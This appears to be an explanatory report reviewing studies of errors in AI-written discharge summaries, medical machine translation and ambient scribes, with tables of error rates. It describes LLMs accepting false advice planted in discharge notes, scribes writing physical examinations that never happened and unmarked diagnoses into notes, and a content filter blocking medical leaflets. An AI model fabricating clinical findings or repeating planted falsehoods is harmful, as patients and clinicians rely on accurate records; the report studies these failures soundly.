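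The low rate of invented content is still plausible, because the system checked for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note. These links do little to help readers find omissions, since information left out of the summary has no link.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers on what the drafts lacked. Some left out plans for stable long-term conditions. Some didn't fully convey that the diagnosis was uncertain or that doctors were considering alternatives. Others included the information but didn't emphasize it enough.

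Omission and distortion can overlap. Suppose a note reads "probably pneumonia, but we have not ruled out a clot in the lung" and the draft reads "pneumonia". The model has omitted the possible clot and, by dropping "probably", made the diagnosis more certain than the doctor did, so a reviewer could reasonably record either error.

Doctors judged that 88 of the 100 drafts had no potential for harm even without editing. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later decided that it posed no risk. The results come from 11 senior doctors on one general medicine ward, who knew their patients and could easily spot what was missing, an advantage that a family doctor who receives the summary a week later doesn't have.

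### How doctors' own summaries compare

Doctors make these errors as well. Williams also led *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which compared the narrative sections of discharge summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and by doctors for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Twenty-two doctors evaluated the summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and checked both versions for errors against the full notes from the stay. The table gives averages per summary.

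| | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Distortions | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Additions | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 Turbo had received all the notes, so retrieval can't explain why it omitted twice as much as the doctors. The difference in additions could be due to chance. The model's individual errors were about as harmful as the doctors', so its summaries probably scored worse for harm because they contained more errors. Across both groups, 11 errors could have caused permanent harm, and ten of those were omissions.

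Some of the doctors' additions were probably true. A doctor who has looked after a patient for four days may know something that nobody wrote down, such as a daughter's plan to move in and help. A reviewer with only the notes would have to mark that detail as a hallucination. Restricting a model to restating the notes would keep it from inventing such details, but it would also limit the summary to what somebody recorded.

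Despite the extra errors, reviewers rated the two sets about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference. They found the model's summaries more concise and less comprehensive. Spangler (2026), in the November Newsday article *Study*, similarly reports that Stony Brook University research found AI-written care plans for patients leaving hospital "much simpler, more concise" than doctors' versions. A shorter text is easier to read, but readers can't tell from its length alone whether the model removed repetition or something the patient needed.

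Models do not omit more than doctors in every comparison. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied 100 general medicine admissions and concluded that the model's summaries were at least as complete as the doctors' but contained more invented content. The balance between additions and omissions therefore depends on the product and on how thorough the doctors are.

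Doctors did better in several smaller or earlier studies. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from 2024, physicians' notes scored higher than the model's for correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and completeness (4.16 against 4.00). *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* found that people also wrote better histories for 20 children with orthopaedic problems, with the largest gap in the description of the accident.

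Doctors may lose some of this advantage when a record is very long. *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT for the Summarization of Patient Medical Histories* (Karino, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 68 discharge summaries by ChatGPT with versions by junior doctors. The junior doctors' summaries were more factual and more complete overall, but there was no significant difference for stays of more than three months. Only 12 patients had stayed that long, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. ChatGPT also worked from interim summaries that staff had written during the stay, so people had already done much of the selecting.

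## Errors in machine translation of medical instructions and conversations

Translation doesn't require the hardest decision in summarizing, which is what to leave out. But the system still has to interpret each word of the source, and if it misinterprets one, the patient can receive instructions that the doctor never gave.

### How a translation changes a claim

Many errors start with a word that has several meanings. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, describe a reminder to check the position of a nasogastric tube (a feeding tube that runs through the nose to the stomach) before each feeding. In the translation, the feeding tube became a "test tube".

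Sometimes the target language requires a detail that the source doesn't give. Chinese, for example, has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother. Suppose an English record mentions that a woman's uncle has haemophilia, a bleeding disorder caused by a faulty gene on the X chromosome. She may carry the gene too if he is her mother's brother, but his illness has almost no bearing on her own risk if he is her father's brother. A system that picks either word adds a claim that the record doesn't contain, whereas a human interpreter could ask which uncle it was.

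Abbreviations are hard to translate because they carry little information about their meaning. After a sprain, doctors often recommend RICE (rest, ice, compression and elevation), which a system could translate as the food. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), potentially harmful errors came from two sources, abbreviations and the explanation of diagnoses and results.

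These problems get worse in languages with little training text. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train LLMs. Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese each make up more than 1% of it, while Tagalog and Haitian Creole each make up less than 0.1%. A model's training data may include thousands of Spanish sentences about feeding tubes and hardly any in Haitian Creole.

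A model that hasn't recovered the meaning of a sentence keeps choosing tokens, and nothing in that process tests whether it got the meaning right. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) gives an example from a test of commercial speech translation. A speaker mentioned "engineering leads" at his company who no longer wrote code. One system misrecognized "leads" as "leaks" and produced Chinese text about a leak of engineering information, followed by a question about who was responsible. Someone who knew only Chinese would have read about a security incident that the speaker never mentioned.

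### Dedicated translation models and LLMs

Two kinds of model translate medical text. A dedicated translation model, also called a neural machine translation model, is trained only to translate. An LLM can do many other tasks and translates when prompted.

A dedicated translation model is about as close as software can get to having a built-in restate-only restriction, because it was never trained to answer questions or give advice. But it chooses tokens much as an LLM does, so it can still add content that isn't in the source.

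Dedicated models also tend to work on one sentence at a time. Suppose a doctor's first sentence names a tablet and an inhaler, and a later one reads "Use it twice a day." Spanish uses a different form of "it" for each, so a system given only the later sentence has to guess. An LLM can read the whole document, and a prompt can specify that the reader is the parent of a sick child. The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* describes Google Translate as mainly a dedicated model with LLM components added.

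Seattle Children's Hospital had to choose between a dedicated translation model (Microsoft's Azure AI Translator) and an LLM. According to Martos and colleagues, its language staff tried both on two discharge instructions per language and preferred the dedicated model. The hospital's informatics leaders strongly agreed because they worried that an LLM might hallucinate in material meant for patients. Their caution was reasonable, but two documents per language is very little evidence, and a narrower tool isn't necessarily more faithful.

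### Discharge instructions in four languages

Martos and colleagues then tested the dedicated model on 34 discharge instructions that the hospital had issued, divided into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Both the model and professional translators translated every section into Spanish, Vietnamese, simplified Chinese and Somali. Other professional translators scored the results without knowing which translations came from the model, and the same person scored both versions of each instruction.

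The table shows how often the scorers found an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the software matched the professionals when the translations were compared section by section. Eight of the software's whole instructions contained errors, compared with four of the professionals', a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Somali, 33 of the software's 34 translations contained clinically consequential errors.

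More than half of the professionals' Chinese instructions contained at least one consequential error, so a hospital that rejects the software can't assume that professional translation is safe. Professional translation would still be much safer than the software in every language tested except Spanish.

One of the worst errors was an omission in an asthma plan. The English instructions were for a child who felt unwell to take both rescue and controller medicines to avoid getting worse. The translation kept the words about not feeling good but left out the medicines. Another translation listed "changes in poetry" instead of changes in sensation as a possible risk of surgery. Martos and colleagues use these examples to explain their severity scale and don't state whether the software or a person made each error.

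The study has no separate counts of additions, omissions and distortions. In Chinese, the software trailed the professionals by 0.49 points out of 5 for adequacy, which includes completeness, and by 0.95 points for preserving meaning. The software therefore probably kept most of the information but distorted a good deal of it.

In Somali, it scored badly on every measure, including 2.08 out of 5 for fluency. A Somali-speaking parent would at least have noticed that something was wrong with the text, but would not have known what the doctor meant.

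The hospital tried to improve the model with its own translated leaflets. It supplied 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese, but bilingual staff judged that only the Vietnamese translations improved. The vendor didn't offer this option for Somali, where the need was greatest.

Different people scored each language, so stricter scorers may account for some of the variation between languages. The scorers may also have recognized the software's style. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 92% and 13%.

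### Written translations by LLMs

LLMs still translate some languages better than others. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 20 instructions that doctors had written for individual children. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing who or what had produced them.

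GPT-4o was about as good as professional translators in Spanish and Bengali, generally somewhat worse in Arabic and Chinese, and much worse in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, it averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professionals. Both a dedicated model and an LLM therefore did poorly in Somali, which suggests that the cause is largely the language and the text available for training.

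The amount of online text in a language doesn't explain the Bengali results so well. Researchers usually class Bengali as underrepresented online, yet GPT-4o scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5. A hospital can't predict translation quality from the amount of text in a language, so it has to test each language.

The best results are for translations into Spanish. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 randomly chosen instructions from one emergency department. They first refined their prompt on batches of 10 to 20 other instructions. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified interpreters reviewed the translations, which averaged between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 on every measure.

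A reviewer gave only one translation a score of 3 or lower, the level the team considered unacceptable for clinical use. The reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* as a translation of "concussion", but the team decided that it was a normal term that only some Spanish speakers use.

That leaves no confirmed unacceptable translations out of 100. This result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which could affect many patients at a large hospital. The study had no human translations for comparison, so it can't show whether Claude did better or worse than a professional would have.

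Wu and colleagues compared how the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translated four emergency instructions. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors in the Albanian and Portuguese translations by Copilot and Google Translate. They found none in the Vietnamese translations or in any of ChatGPT-4's. Copilot also runs on an LLM, so the difference isn't simply between LLMs and dedicated translation models. With four instructions and one translator per language, the study is too small to show that ChatGPT-4 is safe.

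*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. Both tools did worse in Russian. The review *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) reports Russian accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instructions.

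Kokorelias and colleagues point to clinicians' long sentences, many clauses and unusual uses of words as the cause of the errors in Russian. A shortage of training text is an unlikely cause, because Russian is common online. If the writing is the cause, a hospital could improve its translations by having doctors write more simply in English.

### The newest models and an automatic score

Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested the most recent LLMs of any of these studies: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model translated 22 English documents on vaccines and cancer into eight languages and then back into English. A program called LaBSE turned the original and final texts into lists of numbers and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 the highest score.

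The models averaged between 0.921 and 0.987. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Tagalog 0.950, close to Spanish at 0.954. This is encouraging because an earlier study the researchers cite found many more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish.

However, the score can't show that the dangerous errors are gone. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss an invented dose or a switch from "take" to "do not take". Such an error changes only one or two words in a long document, so the two lists of numbers would barely differ.

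They also point to the close resemblance among the four models' translations, arguing that a model making systematic errors would diverge from the others. This comparison can reveal errors peculiar to one model but not errors that several share. In Ding's test, a speaker described steady technical progress as a "march", and four of the five systems translated the word as the month.

The models may also have been trained on these documents, since the English originals and the professional translations are public. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the order of the sentences and found no significant change in 83% of the combinations of model and language. This is evidence against the models having memorized whole documents, but they could still have done well by memorizing individual sentences.

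Two of the 704 translations failed completely because a content filter blocked Kimi K2, probably in response to anatomical or disease terms. A missing leaflet is a large omission, but staff would notice it.

### Spoken conversations

In most speech translation systems, one program turns the speech into text, a second translates the text, and a third may read the translation aloud. If the first program transcribes a word incorrectly, the error can carry through to the final output, and the patient has no written source to check it against.

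*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* tested the Google Translate app on doctors' natural speech, including "ums", repetitions and half-finished sentences. The researchers took 14 passages from recordings of outpatient visits, and one researcher read each passage into the app once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters translated the same passages from the original recordings. Other translators put all the results back into English, and researchers compared these versions with the doctors' words. A clinician then judged which discrepancies mattered medically, without knowing whether they came from the app or an interpreter.

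The table shows how many of the 14 passages had a clinically significant error.

| Language | Google Translate | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| All passages | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

In one error, the phrase "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning." The translation kept the main words but changed the relationship between them, so a patient who should take a medicine every day might conclude that it was only for certain days. In another passage, an explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, became advice about "self-prevention".

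The overall difference is large, but its size is uncertain for two reasons. The app had only one attempt at each passage in each language, so an unlucky reading could count as a translation error. The translators may also have introduced errors when they put the results back into English, which could have affected both the app's results and the interpreters', though not necessarily equally.

The scoring may also have been uneven, because one researcher reviewed the app's results and another reviewed the interpreters'. The two had agreed closely in an earlier joint trial on 20 passages, but the clinician saw only the passages they flagged. If the app's reviewer was stricter, the app's error count would be too high.

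The interpreters' results also depend on who took part. In Amharic, the researchers marked nine of the interpreter's 14 passages as wrong, and the clinician judged three of them significant. These errors may be due more to that one interpreter than to the language.

### A trial with a better result

Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a system that their own university had built to translate speech between English and Spanish. Before translating, LingualAI refines the transcript using the earlier conversation and a list of medical terms. This step could correct a drug name that was transcribed wrongly, but it could also change a correct but unusual name to a more familiar one.

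Native speakers acted out three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 33 lines in all. LingualAI and certified interpreters translated each line, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5.

The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the system is at most slightly worse than the interpreters. The researchers set the limit in advance at 0.30 points. LingualAI would pass only if the upper end of the statistical range around its average shortfall was below that limit.

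| Quality | Average shortfall | Upper end of range | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |
| Confidence in clinical use | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |

Singh and colleagues conclude that LingualAI preserved the medical content and that its main weakness was a stiff, unnatural voice. Their review of the recordings supports this, since most of the remaining problems were misplaced pauses and flat intonation.

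But an average is a poor test for rare, serious errors. Suppose the system matched an interpreter on 32 of the 33 lines but reversed the meaning of the other, which scored 1 instead of 5. The average for meaning would fall by 4/33, or 0.12 points. Two reversed lines would lower it by 0.24, still less than the permitted 0.30. Nothing suggests that LingualAI reversed any lines, but a hospital would want to know how many errors were dangerous, as well as the average.

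The clinicians also agreed little on individual ratings (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). They had no joint training in how to score, and some dropped out before the third scenario. When the researchers applied a stricter margin of 0.20 to the first two scenarios, only terminology passed.

### Prepared speech and spontaneous speech

The scripts probably made LingualAI's task easier. In November 2026, Ding compared how five commercial systems and 26 human interpreters translated prepared and spontaneous English speech into Chinese. The prepared recording was a speech by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and the spontaneous one was an interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic. Neither was medical, but the interview had the repetitions and changes of direction that are common in consultations.

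Two experienced interpreters scored each translation by counting one point for each major error and a fifth of a point for each minor one. The best system beat 22 and 21 of the 26 people on the two halves of the prepared speech, but only three and six of them on the two halves of the interview.

People and machines also made different errors. The table compares the three best systems with the four people whose total scores on the first half of the interview were closest to theirs.

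| Average number of errors | Systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors of meaning or logic | 11.0 | 5.75 |
| Major omissions | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Minor omissions | 0.67 | 10.50 |

The people left things out, which is the most common error among medical interpreters, while the systems kept nearly everything but distorted more of it. Ding suggests that distortions may be riskier even when the total scores are equal, because nothing in the output shows the listener that it is wrong. This seems right for many medical conversations, since a patient may ask about a missing dose but has no reason to question a wrong one. However, Ding didn't test this on listeners, and an omitted warning can be just as hard to notice.

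In one exchange, a guest said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all." The system that performed best on the prepared speech merged the two remarks into a thank-you for not making the guest attend in person. None of the systems marked changes of speaker. In a consultation, the same error could attach a patient's "no" to the end of a doctor's instruction.

Better speech recognition would solve only part of the problem. Speech recognition mistakes accounted for four of that system's five major errors on the second half of the prepared speech, but only 18% on the first half of the interview, where the system had usually recognized the words and still got the meaning wrong.

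Each kind of speech came from a single recording, so the speakers, their pace and the conversational setting may explain some of the difference. The test used February 2026 versions of the systems.

### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast between LingualAI and Google Translate comes from the languages involved. LingualAI worked only between English and Spanish, while 24 of Google Translate's 28 clinically significant errors were in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. Accuracy also varied by language in an earlier study, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021), in which native speakers assessed 20 common phrases in seven languages. Wu and colleagues quote the study's accuracy figures, which ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian.

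Translation quality also depends on the model, but no model is best in every language. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites a study in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* describes an evaluation of 400 GPT-4o translations in which accuracy and completeness varied by language. Reviewers generally found the translations readable, but some contained potentially harmful errors.

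Some results seem to conflict because studies count errors in different units. Kong and colleagues' figure of at least 90% accuracy for Chinese is per sentence, while Martos and colleagues found a consequential error in 88% of the software's Chinese instructions. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being right and errors occur independently, a ten-sentence instruction has a 35% chance of being right throughout. The two studies also used different models and definitions of an error.

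The studies also differed in who scored the translations. Professional translators judged the Seattle instructions, bilingual clinicians judged LingualAI, and a program judged the newest LLMs. Translators may mark down awkward phrases that doctors would accept, and doctors may be better at recognizing a dangerous change in treatment. But doctors and interpreters gave Claude's Spanish translations almost identical scores, so the scorer's profession doesn't always matter.

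Nearly all of this evidence concerns translation from English, which covers what the doctor tells the patient. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a systematic review that found higher error rates in longer discussions and in translation into English. LingualAI performed well in both directions, but only with scripted Spanish. When a patient describes chest pain in Burmese, an error in the English translation can affect the diagnosis.

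## When a faithful restatement still misleads

A restatement can match its source and still mislead, either because the source is wrong or because the reader needs more than the source contains. For example, when a patient and clinician speak through an interpreter, an ambient scribe works from a conversation that may already include the interpreter's mistakes.

### Interpreter errors that reach the chart

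*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial scribes on recordings of five scripted visits in English and Spanish, with 20 interpreter errors written into the scripts. Three medical students played the patient, the clinician and the interpreter. Scribe A carried 11 of the errors (55%) into its notes, and scribe B carried 12 (60%). The table sorts the 20 errors first by type and then by whose words the interpreter got wrong.

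| Interpreter's errors | Number in scripts | Carried over by scribe A | Carried over by scribe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Additions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| In the patient's words | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| In the clinician's words | 10 | 3 | 2 |

In one visit, the clinician asked in English about black stools or bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about bright red blood, and the patient answered "No". Both scribes recorded that the patient denied black stools. That is a fair summary of the English question and the answer, but nobody had asked the patient about black stools. The next doctor would assume that somebody had ruled out this sign of bleeding.

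Rabotin and colleagues counted such false denials as carried-over errors, although the interpreter never mentioned the symptom. Without these borderline cases, the rates fall to 45% and 55%.

In another visit, a caregiver said in Spanish that a patient coughed at night and wheezed when he breathed. The interpreter left out the wheezing, and so did scribe B. Scribe A, which had explicit Spanish support, recovered it from the original Spanish but wrote "nighttime wheezing", which is narrower than what the caregiver said. Including the wheezing improved the note, but the clinician had made decisions without hearing about it and would learn of it only by reading the draft carefully.

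A note can also be correct even though the patient was told something wrong. One clinician advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter changed this to every four. Both scribes recorded six hours, so the researchers counted the error as not carried over into the notes. With 500 mg tablets, the interpreter's version allowed up to 6 g a day instead of 4 g, enough to risk liver damage. The low rates for errors in the clinician's words are therefore weak evidence that the patient was safe.

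The study used only 20 chosen errors and August 2025 versions of the scribes, so it can't show how often this happens in clinics. But it shows that the instruction "restate the source" is ambiguous when the source contains two versions of the same sentence.

### Wrong words in the transcript

Most AI scribes transcribe the visit and then have an LLM write the note from the transcript. If the transcript is wrong, the note can be faithful to it and still misreport the visit.

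Developers usually judge transcripts by word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Word error rate counts every word equally. For *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians rated how much the errors in 298 transcribed patient statements would change their understanding of the patient. Two of the statements show the problem with counting words equally.

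| Patient's words | Transcript | Word error rate | Clinical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not throat", in a 17-word answer about swelling | "not so", plus one stray word | 2/17 = 12% | Significant |
| "been feeling fine", in a 6-word answer about nausea | "it's sitting fine" | 2/6 = 33% | None |

Each transcript has two wrong words, but the harmless one has almost three times the word error rate because the answer is shorter. The other transcript lost the patient's clear denial. The patient was having trouble breathing, and the doctor had asked whether their throat was closing up, a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Across the statements, word error rate correlated only weakly with the clinicians' ratings (about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking).

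A low error rate can still leave many important errors in the transcript of a whole medical visit. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) tested Google's NotebookLM on 12 simulated visits averaging 14 minutes. The model got wrong or left out only 3.3% of the words, yet the transcripts averaged 19 errors each that changed the meaning of a word or phrase. On average, eight of the 19 involved medical terms, and telling the model which terms to expect did not help. Transcripts of new recordings with better audio and no overlapping speech had roughly half as many meaning-changing errors.

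NotebookLM also credited an average of 48 words per visit to the wrong speaker. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports similar complaints from users about notes that confused patients' statements with those of their caregivers.

Background noise can make AI-written notes much less safe even when it adds few transcription errors. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed noise into 272 simulated consultations and kept the note-writing model the same. Steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe outputs, as scored by an LLM judge against facts that physicians had checked. In their examples, pain that had lasted "two hours" became pain for "two days", and the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb became three or four steps.

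Jiang and colleagues reduced unsafe outputs in heavy noise by requiring an exact quotation from the transcript for high-stakes content. This can remove claims that the LLM invented, but it can't catch a transcription error like "two days", because the quotation matches the faulty transcript.

### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose an interpreter keeps a claim intact with probability 0.98, the transcription step with probability 0.97 and the summarizer with probability 0.95. These figures are invented. If the steps are independent, the claim survives all three with probability

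0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.903

Each step fails at most one time in 20, but together the steps lose or alter about one claim in ten. If a visit contains 20 important claims and errors in different claims are also independent, all 20 remain intact only about 13% of the time (0.903²⁰).

The steps may not be independent, because the same claims can be hard for all of them. The interpreter, the transcription software and the summarizer might all get an unusual drug name wrong, for example. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 95% of claims would survive, because any claim lost at another step would also be lost at the weakest one. If they never overlapped, 90% would survive. So the amount of overlap alone can't make the result much worse than the simple calculation suggests.

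A bigger danger is that a step's success rate changes when its input is poor. A summarizer that keeps 95% of claims from a clean transcript may keep fewer from a garbled one. But a later step can also repair an earlier mistake. In *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a study of transcribed medical lectures, speech recognition turned "Inhalation" into "Annihilation" in a lecture on anthrax, and a later processing step corrected it. Scribe A, by contrast, could recover the wheezing because it had access to the Spanish and did not depend on the interpreter.

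*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites research arguing that scribe errors fall disproportionately on people with speech disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents. An average survival rate of 90% could mean 95% for four-fifths of patients and 70% for the rest.

When one model's output becomes the next model's source, small changes can grow. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small LLMs translate texts from English into another language and back up to 100 times. In the original of one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs wrecked a passing car. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined. After 100 rounds, a small car was compensated for a collision with a rock.

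Texts lost accuracy much more slowly when translated through French than through Thai, and lower temperatures and more restrictive prompts reduced the loss. Hospital records don't go through 100 translations, and current models are far better than the ones in this test. But even two steps can reduce accuracy, as Asgari and colleagues found when a model listed facts and then wrote notes from that list.

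### False claims planted in hospital notes

Sometimes a person has written an error into the chart. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, researchers led by Mahmud Omar tested whether LLMs detect such errors. They used real discharge notes, and physicians inserted one false recommendation into each. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

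Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in discharge notes, compared with 8.9% for health myths from Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports 20 models, while Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine.

These figures come from a basic prompt that, as *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* explains, asked the models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, so they are not error rates for summaries. The models failed at a task that a restate-only restriction doesn't assign. A summarizer that repeats the advice about cold milk is doing what the restriction requires, and the study suggests that many models wouldn't notice the problem even if asked to look for it.

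Zahraei and colleagues found that models sometimes override a document's false claims instead of repeating them. The most likely explanation is that a model overrides claims it has clearly learned are false, such as the sun orbiting the earth, but accepts plausible advice it has no strong reason to doubt. A doctor reading the summary can't tell whether the model overrode a claim or accepted it.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that how a claim is written affects the models more than whether it is correct. The comparison with Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the Reddit posts and discharge notes contained different claims. Some of the Reddit myths, such as the benefits of rectal garlic, are easier to reject than the claim that cold milk helps a sore oesophagus. The models also did well on a third set, invented clinical scenarios validated by physicians, so medical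 language alone probably doesn't explain the high rate for discharge notes. Testing the same claims in both styles would be better.

Some models did much better than average. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, and models with more than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) typically accepted fewer than 25%. These models are older, so the averages probably overstate the problem for the best current models.

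### When a note needs more than anyone said

A faithful restatement can also mislead by giving the reader too little information. Clinicians often write a SOAP note, which has sections for the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the clinician's judgment (assessment) and the next steps (plan). A doctor may form a judgment without saying it aloud, so a note limited to what was said could leave the assessment almost empty.

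In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that strict checks mislabel much legitimate clinical reasoning as hallucination. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. Their classification has five tiers, with the second split in two.

| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
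| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Equivalent drug name | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | Nothing about cancer in the family | Family history of colorectal cancer | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | Allergy to penicillin only | Allergy to sulfonamides | Hallucinated |

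In one study, an LLM judge checked SOAP notes generated from 100 consultations. When the judge rejected everything not explicitly stated, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%, after the judge was told to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences and was given reference material on diseases and drug names.

The first judge was too literal. It rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because he had used the brand name Zestril. Few advocates of faithfulness would defend this, and Maynez and colleagues' definition of hallucination already excludes paraphrases. Vachhani and colleagues don't report how much of the 26-point drop came from fixing such mistakes and how much from accepting inferences, so their figures leave open the harder question of whether tier 3 belongs in a note. The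 judge and the humans could also have similar averages without flagging the same claims.

The patient in their sample note said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the model recorded a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the model's figure assumes he smoked a pack a day. If he smoked two, the correct figure would be 30.

US guidelines recommend lung cancer screening from age 50 to 80 for people with at least 20 pack-years who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. The patient had quit ten years earlier, and the note gave his age as 54, which wasn't in the transcript either. If the age was right, the guessed pack-years could keep him from getting a scan.

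Claims that a colleague could misread can also meet the second judge's standard. The doctor in the sample ordered tests and never named a diagnosis, but the note's assessment begins with "Peptic ulcer disease", without the word "likely". The plan suggests considering a referral to a stomach specialist, which the doctor never mentioned. Vachhani and colleagues accept the referral because guidelines recommend it. They accept "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

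### Why an unmarked inference is risky

Readers rely on a clinical note's headings to know where a claim came from. They take a symptom under "subjective" as the patient's report and a finding under "objective" as something a clinician observed. If an inference appears under either heading without being marked, readers will take it the same way. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which two of three commercial scribes wrote physical examinations that never happened into notes of telephone consultations. The scribes had turned parts of the patient's history into examination findings.

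Clinicians' own notes can also go beyond what they said aloud. Fox and colleagues found a clinician-written note that turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. But a doctor who writes a diagnosis can explain the reasoning behind it. If the software added the diagnosis and the doctor signed the note without noticing, perhaps nobody did that reasoning.

An inference written in one clinical note can become source material for later summaries. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted tentative diagnoses into the records of real hospital stays and had LLMs summarize them. The main model repeated 24.6% of the inserted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Scores on standard measures of summary quality did not detectably change.

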